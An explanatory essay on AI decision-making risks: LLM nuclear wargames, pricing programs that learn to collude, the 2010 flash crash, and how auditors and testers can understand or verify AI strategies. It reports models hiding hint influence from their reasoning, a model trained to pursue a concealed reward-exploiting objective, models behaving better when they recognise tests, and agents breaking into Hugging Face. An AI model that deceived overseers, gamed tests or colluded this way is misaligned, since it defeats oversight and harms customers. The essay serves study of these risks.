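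An experiment with different languages offers some support for the training-text explanation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a country that could win a contest over resources by launching a nuclear strike on a rival that had only conventional forces. The earlier rounds were identical, and only the language of the prompt varied. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. One plausible reason is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, although the two languages may also activate different functional emotions.

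Jensen and colleagues' own tests found much less escalation than Payne did. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 nuclear crises and asked each model to recommend one of five responses. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of answers. Part of the gap arises because these percentages count single answers rather than whole games. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, and a model with a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 26% of such games. That is still far below Payne's 64–86%, which suggests that the competition, the scoring or the scenarios led the models to escalate more.

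The recommendations were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, changing the order of the options each time, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. A government might get a nuclear threat the first time it asked and a diplomatic note the second. A human adviser's horror of nuclear weapons would presumably not depend on the order of the options.

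Other simulations have ended more peacefully. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a language model replayed a simplified Cuban missile crisis 60 times, and 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation, though the model almost certainly knew how the real crisis ended. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

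The systems in Payne's experiment most likely escalated because the rules and briefings rewarded it and their training text contained arguments for it. Their lack of horror may also have made them more willing to escalate, but the experiment can't show how much difference horror would have made.

### How people play

Nobody has reported human results from Payne's game, so the models may have been no more aggressive than people playing by the same rules, who might also use simulated nuclear weapons to avoid losing a game. League and Dawson note that wargames in general push people towards action more than real crises do.

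*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. The experts and the models agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model and on how the researchers set up the simulation. For example, the models' aggressiveness depended on whether they first wrote out an imaginary discussion between the players or simply stated the team's decisions. This is better evidence than Payne's that models and people differ, but it comes from older models and doesn't support a single figure for how much more aggressive the models are.

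*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six more recent models with groups of students, giving both the same briefings and choices in exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% of the time in the second, which the wildfire exercise did not have. Each decision had between three and six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students 17–33% of the time, about the same as the models' second-round agreement. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The study doesn't report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so the disagreement can't be attributed to how machines think.

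Before Payne's study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already found that all five models tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Later studies have mainly shown that the result depends strongly on the design of the game.

### Petrov's decision

The standard example of human hesitation is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

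Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning, though people often tell the story as a victory of human feeling over machine logic, and he did tell the Washington Post in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut. A real first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and he didn't trust the satellite system, which was new. A computer could have used all of these facts if someone had given it the radar data and some idea of what a first strike would look like.

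Claude reasoned similarly in one of Payne's games, a first-strike scenario whose briefing reported that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Claude first stood its forces down, because the intelligence had significant gaps and acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It escalated later in the game. In another game with the same briefing, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4. So a model can hesitate for the reasons Petrov gave, but it can't be relied on to do so.

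Petrov's case shows that a person can refuse to believe an alarm that the official system presents as certain. It doesn't show how often people do this, or whether he did it because of unease or reasoning. No one knows what would have happened if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, since his job was to pass on warnings and other people would have decided whether to launch. We may also know only about the cases that ended well, because a war started by another officer's mistake might have left nobody to report it.

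### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

In markets, programs can cause harm by competing less aggressively than people want. Competition keeps prices down because each seller can win customers by undercutting the others. Sellers would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but an agreement to do so is a cartel and usually a crime. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term autonomous algorithmic collusion for cases where programs cause such high prices even though nobody designed them to collude.

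Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed how this can happen in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two sellers, each with a program that chose one of 15 prices every period. The programs could not send messages, and they started with no knowledge of the market. They used a simple method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much profit each price will eventually bring after each combination of last period's prices. With 15 × 15 combinations and 15 prices to choose from, that makes 3,375 estimates. After each sale, the program updates one of them:

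new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and 0.95 is the weight it gives to profit one period later. The program tries random prices often at first and less often over time.

In this market, each item costs 1 to make. Ordinary competition would bring the price to about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Suppose both programs have settled on 1.80 and A then cuts its price to 1.60. The prices below are invented for illustration, but the profits follow from the demand formula Calvano and colleagues used, with 10,000 potential customers.

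| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3,266 | 3,266 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 3,634 | 2,177 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2,725 | 2,725 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 3,042 | 3,042 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3,266 | 3,266 |

Compared with leaving its price alone, A gains 368 in period 1 by taking some of B's customers, then loses 541 in period 2 and 224 in period 3 after B matches the cut. Even with later profits given less weight, A is about 350 worse off. After enough repetitions, a program will have a lower estimate for cutting the price than for keeping it high. If B never responded, A would earn 3,634 in every period, and cutting the price would be the better choice.

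When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and both then gradually returned to the high price. With two sellers, the programs' profits were about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone would be weaker evidence of collusion, since a program that has not explored enough may never have discovered that a lower price is more profitable. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argue in *Collusion by Mistake* (2024) that this explains much of what such simulations find. The retaliation is hard to explain by too little exploration, but the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods in an unchanging market to learn it, which would take centuries for a shop that updated its prices once a day.

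### German petrol stations

German petrol stations change their prices several times a day and must by law report each change. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany around 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change their prices more often and react faster to rivals.

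Stations that seemed to have adopted the software increased their margins (the pump price minus the wholesale cost) by about 9% on average, but only where they had competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did, enough to turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10.

If the software had only helped stations judge demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which fits programs (or their owners) slowly learning not to undercut each other. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers guessed which stations had the software and could not see how it worked. Some neighbouring stations may also have bought it from the same supplier.

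### Language models that set prices and programs that trade

Language models may not need a year to arrive at high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put them in a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but they soon charged more than the competitive price. They could do this quickly because they had already been trained on text about markets.

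Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the models were told not to do anything that would undermine profit, and lower when they were told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A manager might write either instruction without any thought of a cartel. Fish and colleagues also found that customers paid more partly because the models were trying to avoid starting a price war, which we would call caution in a person.

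Such agents can also restrict competition without agreeing on a price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that chose how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them, as human cartels sometimes divide customers or territories.

The same thing can happen in financial trading. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and that every 1,000 shares they buy pushes the price up by $1. If they compete, each does best by buying about 3,333 shares, which raises the price to $106.67 and earns each about $11,100. If both hold back and buy 2,500, the price rises only to $105 and each earns $12,500. Sellers then get a lower price, which is also further from the share's true value.

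Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a more complicated version of this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), and found that Q-learning programs learned to hold back in two ways. In calm markets, the programs watched the price for signs that another program had bought too much, and punished that program by trading aggressively themselves. In noisy markets, they could not tell which program had traded aggressively, but some had lost money by chance when they did so themselves and rarely tried it again. The researchers call this second route "artificial stupidity". It resembles a person avoiding an option because of one bad experience, and it raised profits because all the programs made the same mistake. These simulations don't show how common such behaviour is in real markets.

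### Why competition law has difficulty with this

Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European Union law bans agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. A firm that watches its rival's prices and independently decides not to undercut them is usually within the law, since courts could hardly forbid firms to notice what their rivals charge.

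Pricing software poses little difficulty for antitrust law when people have first agreed to fix prices. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers, using pricing programs to carry out their agreement. Authorities can also act when competitors give private data to the same supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, partly on those grounds.

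Calvano's programs exchanged no private data, and nobody agreed to anything. Each owner could truthfully say that they had told a program to maximize profit and had never contacted a competitor. Investigators would find no conspiracy in the owners' emails, although customers would pay almost as much as if there had been one. The harm is familiar, but the failure mode is novel because the evidence that people know to look for is missing.

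Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, has proposed banning pricing programs with certain properties, such as punishing a rival's price cut. Investigators can test a program for this by feeding it a price cut and watching its response, which they can't do with an executive. But a program that matches a competitor's lower price may just be competing. Returning to a high price afterwards is suspicious, but honest sellers also do this when a price war ends.

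### The flash crash

Programs can also do damage before anyone can respond. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny a share.

The programs involved were simple by today's standards. According to an investigation by two American regulators, an investment company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it would sell 900 contracts if 10,000 had been traded and 3,600 if 40,000 had. High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which increased the volume without bringing in anyone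 who wanted to keep them. As the volume rose, the company's program would sell more, even though the price was already falling. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. An automatic five-second halt in trading then gave other buyers time to step in, and prices began to recover.

Selling in proportion to volume is sensible in a normal market, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. The rule failed because other programs had made the volume misleading. Some researchers put less blame on the selling program than the regulators did, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing fake orders that had contributed to the fall. Although the selling program's rule was simple, the regulators took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of about half an hour of trading.

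## Can people understand an unfamiliar strategy well enough to audit it?

The regulators who reconstructed the flash crash were examining a simple rule that a person had written, but auditors of AI systems often have to judge decisions whose reasons nobody recorded. Reviewers usually start by asking what a competent person would have done. For example, a hospital investigating a death asks whether a reasonable doctor would have chosen the same treatment.

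Comparing a system's decisions with what a competent person would do fails when the system is better than people, or merely different from them. This comparison led commentators to take AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, including 50 that no competent person would have made. Of those 50, 30 are improvements and 20 are blunders. A reviewer who rejects all 50 loses the improvements, while one who trusts the system and accepts them all lets the blunders through. To do better, the reviewer has to find out why the system made each choice.

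### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's reasons comes from chess. AlphaZero's thinking is not wholly alien, although it taught itself the game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They worked in four stages:

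1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected positions where the two preferred different moves. The ideas behind these disagreements had probably developed late in training, so they were likely to be complex.
2. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero favoured with sequences it had examined and rejected. They looked for a pattern of neuron activity that was consistently stronger in the favoured sequence, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something. They call such a pattern a concept.
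3. They tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They found other positions where the same pattern separated good plans from worse ones, and trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them. This student had initially agreed with the full version on fewer than 20% of the moves. They then tested it on positions it had not seen.
4. They tested whether each concept was new to people, by trying to rebuild its pattern from the network's activity on grandmasters' games and then on AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match.

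The second stage is a search for a list of weights *v*, one for each neuron, that solves this problem:

minimise Σ|v| subject to v · z(favoured) ≥ v · z(rejected) after every move

Here *z* is the list of the neurons' activities. Keeping the total weight small makes the concept depend on few neurons. Suppose a network has only three neurons. After one move, their activities are 4, 2 and 7 in the favoured sequence and 4, 1 and 9 in the rejected one. After the next move, they are 3, 5 and 6 in the favoured sequence and 6, 2 and 6 in the rejected one. Only the second neuron is more active in the favoured sequence both times, so the concept puts all its weight on that neuron. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 neurons each.

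The third stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 out of 1,000 candidates. The novelty test is less conclusive than the teaching test, because grandmasters may already know an idea that doesn't appear in a sample of their games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They worked through one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

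| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry may be a misprint, since the paper reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. Either way, the group improved from 25% correct to a little under half.

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the detour, the same sacrifice would have lost. A reviewer who judged the detour alone would have called it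 a wasted move.

The experiment is small, and its reported standard error looks too low. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but gains and losses spread this way would normally give a standard error of at least 0.32. The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared the student program with one trained on randomly chosen positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero solutions, so the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for such moves.

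The greater difficulty for an auditor is that the test measured agreement with AlphaZero. Someone can learn to find the machine's moves without learning to tell when it is wrong. A test of auditing would mix AlphaZero's best moves with unusual bad ones and ask the grandmasters to separate them. An auditor also has to give reasons, and even the researchers had trouble saying exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

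Chess is also an unusually favourable case. The rules determine who has won, and the players' only goal is to win. Researchers can compare a new idea with those people have recorded over centuries. AlphaZero can analyse as many positions as it is given, so a student could in principle keep checking what would have happened after a different move. The grandmasters in the study could not do this, but Schut and colleagues suggest it as a next step. A hospital can't rerun a patient's treatment to see how a different choice would have turned out, and patients care about more than one outcome.

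### Can language models explain themselves?

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, which might make them easier to audit. This text, called a chain of thought, was an important source of evidence about the Hugging Face attack. Some agents had written that they were going outside their task.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, explains why a model's written reasoning can be informative. A network does only limited computation for each fragment of text it produces, so on a hard task it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does when multiplying long numbers on paper. A complicated plan is therefore likely to leave traces in the text. Models may also write down their intentions when they don't need to, because they tend to think aloud.

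A model can make easy decisions without such notes, and its written reasoning about them is much less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, so an auditor relying on the chain of thought would miss the hint's influence in most of these cases.

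Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for picking a wrong answer marked by a hint. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. The omissions need not be deliberate, because a hint can change an answer without affecting the written reasoning. Similarly, in Anthropic's steering experiments, the desperation pattern increased cheating while the text stayed calm.

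Chains of thought are better evidence of what a model considered than of what it did not. An auditor learns something important when a model writes that it plans to fool the scorer, but much less when the text looks innocent, especially if the decision was simple.

Monitorability is the degree to which people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call it a fragile opportunity. They warn that more training on results alone could make the reasoning text drift from ordinary language, and that new model designs might reason without text. Developers' attempts to improve monitorability could also reduce it, since training against suspicious reasoning can teach a model to misbehave without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues ask companies to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

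In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The statement deserves some weight because it reflects badly on OpenAI. One model doesn't establish a trend, but auditors can't assume that a source of evidence they have today will remain in the next version.

### Training models to be understood

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models' solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes checking these solutions as they did checking those of a less heavily trained model.

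Their remedy was a game between models. A small "verifier" learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Retraining the verifier against the sneaky solutions made it harder to fool, so the helpful solutions had to become clearer. People also became better at checking the helpful solutions, even though these had been written to convince a program.

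Training the model to write clearer solutions improved its accuracy less than training it only to be right, a gap that the researchers call a legibility tax. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same method can produce more persuasive mistakes. The researchers could train the verifier only because they had an answer key, which nobody has for a strategy that people have never considered.

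AI companies then took a different approach. Two months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, which was rewarded largely for correct results. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly so that it would not have to train the original to look acceptable. This makes sense if the reasoning is to serve as evidence, but it also means the model is not rewarded for making its reasoning clear. Legibility training can still improve the explanation a model gives at the end, though a clear explanation may leave out what determined the answer.

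### Looking for problems that nobody listed

Most AI audits check a system against a list of known problems. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a list can mislead. The company Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to remove political censorship, and its version passed a fixed set of test questions. Rager and colleagues instead searched without a fixed list, using each topic a model refused to discuss to find related ones, and found many refusals that still followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

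These refusals appeared in a compressed copy of the model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Perplexity's test may have been accurate for the original, and an audit of one version may not hold for a copy that most users would regard as identical. Rager and colleagues also tried their search on a model whose developers had published the topics it was trained to refuse. The search found 83% of them, compared with 77% for simply asking the model. It can find topics that nobody listed, but someone still had to decide to look for refusals.

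It is harder to find out what a model is trying to achieve. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model about supposed errors in the programs that score models' answers during training, and trained it to exploit them. One supposed error was that the programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Further training discouraged the model from revealing its aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then had three days to investigate.

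Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They questioned the model, searched the data and used tools that identify meaningful patterns in its neurons. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

This is encouraging, because the auditors had no list of possible behaviors that included adding chocolate to get higher scores. But the difference in the teams' results is only weak evidence that access matters. If one of the four teams was bound to fail and access made no difference, the team with the least access would still have been the one to fail a quarter of the time. The task was also easier than a real audit, because the teams knew there was something to find and the hidden objective came from documents that people had written and put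 in the training data. An objective that emerged by itself during training would not come from such documents.

The most independent auditors usually have the least access to the system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that outside researchers can typically only try inputs and observe outputs, while a company's own staff can examine everything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving independent auditors secure access to model internals, training processes, records and staff. They define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and level 2, which needs more confidential information, is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.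 They also want audit findings to expire when the system changes, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Even with full access, auditors may disagree about what counts as a problem. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been rated high-risk than white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that a given rating meant the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

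Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups, 75% of people rated high-risk and 25% of those rated low-risk go on to reoffend. Group A has 100 people with each rating, while group B has 40 rated high-risk and 160 rated low-risk. Among people who don't reoffend, 25 of 100 in group A were rated high-risk, compared with 10 of 130 in group B. An auditor who understood every line of the program would still have to decide which of these comparisons mattered.

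### Do the builders understand what they build?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose auditing people's understanding as well as the systems in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. People could probably understand most of it if they read it, but there is too much to read. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who used AI to learn a new tool understood it less well than those who didn't, and were not significantly faster on average.

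A comprehension audit would work like an oral examination:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, so there is no time to cram.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
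4. The auditors decide whether the team understood the work when it approved it, and award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. Each important question needs an adequate answer from at least one person.
5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures can force it to withdraw earlier releases.

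Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share *p* of all projects would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. When only 5% would, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and the company would need 90 to reach 99%. Random audits are good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but they could easily miss the one badly understood project that causes an accident.

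Bodkin and colleagues analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations between early 2024 and mid-2026 to see whether human attention is declining. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier level where there were signs that AI had helped write the code, and to 46% elsewhere. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before. This looks more like overload than neglect, though the number of comments is only a rough guide to understanding, and private companies may differ.

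Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. The proposal also exempts staff from explaining a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can fully do so, so a company could pass every audit without knowing why its model cheats on tests. The audits would be more useful when AI suggests an unfamiliar way of doing the research itself. If an AI agent proposed a strange change to the training process and a team adopted it because the scores went up, someone would have to explain the design and how it might fail.

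### Experts and drugs that people can't explain

One objection to trying to understand unfamiliar strategies is that people already rely on things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Patients also follow a surgeon's advice without being able to check it.

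American courts have made similar compromises with expert agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how they came to oversee regulators whose technical work they could not easily follow. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, and often checked that an agency had followed the procedure instead of judging whether its answer was right.

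This kept some control over experts, but it was slow and produced a lot of paperwork. By Caputo's account, a recent change to a single number in the American air-quality standard involved three years of work, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction. He proposes that when agencies use AI, courts should defer to them if they have audited it against set standards, and not simply because they are experts. The audit would then become the difficult part, because it would need to find problems that the standards did not mention.

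Experts' explanations are not fully reliable either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. If an auditor rejected every language model that failed to mention a hint, the same standard would rule out many human witnesses.

People can reasonably trust something without an explanation, as the objection says, but they have other grounds for trusting drugs and experts. A drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, whereas companies keep changing their AI models and customers keep giving the models new tasks. Experts have licences and reputations to lose, and people know from long experience what tends to sway them, such as money, tiredness and pride. A second doctor may also catch the first one's mistake, but a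 second model is more likely to repeat the mistake of the first model.

How much an explanation matters also depends on how soon people can see the results. A hospital that doesn't know why a program recommends a certain dose can still run a trial and count how many patients recover. A government considering an AI system's strange plan for a nuclear crisis can't test it this way, so it has to judge the plan mostly by whether anyone can explain why it should work.

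## Can a strategy be tested or verified without being understood?

Counting failures can test any system, however strange its reasoning, because it requires only the results. But it takes more cases than most people expect, and unfamiliar strategies tend to violate its assumptions.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

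(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 100 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. Even that rate may be too high, because a chatbot that handled 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

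Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no more deadly, their makers would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

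Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to the smaller figure. But the calculation holds only if the car stays the same, and Waymo keeps changing its software. Its record is more informative about injuries, because human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so a difference shows up much sooner.

### What the count can miss

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose a medical program fails only on patients with a rare blood disorder, and one in 100,000 test patients has it. Three million trials without a failure would include about 30 of these patients, and 30 such trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%. If a specialist clinic then adopts the program, and one in ten of its patients has the disorder, the program could fail in 1% of the clinic's cases. That is 10,000 times the limit of one in a million that the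 test seemed to establish.

Testers try to include the situations they think matter, but they choose them based on how people go wrong. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline.

Trials also have to be independent. A tester might run 1,000 variations on each of 3,000 scenarios and count three million trials. If the system's mistakes depend only on the scenario, there are only 3,000 independent trials, and the failure rate could be one in 1,000.

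Repeated reviews by similar models have the same weakness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found no error in an early draft, but a checking tool called OSVerify did. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of finding the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was older than some of the models that missed the error, so the way it organised the check probably mattered more than the model.

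A tester also has to know what to count. Waymo's crash count, for example, left out its cars' illegal passes of school buses. In *AI Assurance*, a paper from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out that without a systematic list, engineers write tests for the failures they happen to think of. They propose a list of fifteen ways AI systems fail. Such a list makes the gaps in testing less arbitrary, but it won't include a failure that nobody has imagined.

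Badagi and colleagues also warn that an AI agent can reach a correct answer by faulty steps. The agent will pass a test of the answer alone, although the same steps may fail next time. The researchers recommend testing the steps too, which is hard when nobody knows what the right steps for an unfamiliar strategy are.

### When a model recognises the test

A test can also mislead because the system behaves differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

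Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The share of test runs in which it took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

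Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and in 0.1% when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a deception rate of about 1.1%. If the next version recognises 98% of them, they will measure about 0.2%. The model will seem more than five times as honest, although it behaves exactly as before with real users.

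By early 2026 this was disrupting safety testing. Anthropic reported in February that Apollo had decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary tests, the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Testers mostly notice this awareness by reading a model's reasoning, so they could miss it in GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability.

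Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were taking a test. A tester who knows that a model recognises tests therefore still can't tell whether it behaves better or worse in them than in real use. Testers can build tests from records of real work, which are harder to tell apart from real use. They can also weaken the internal patterns a model uses to recognise tests. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

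### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

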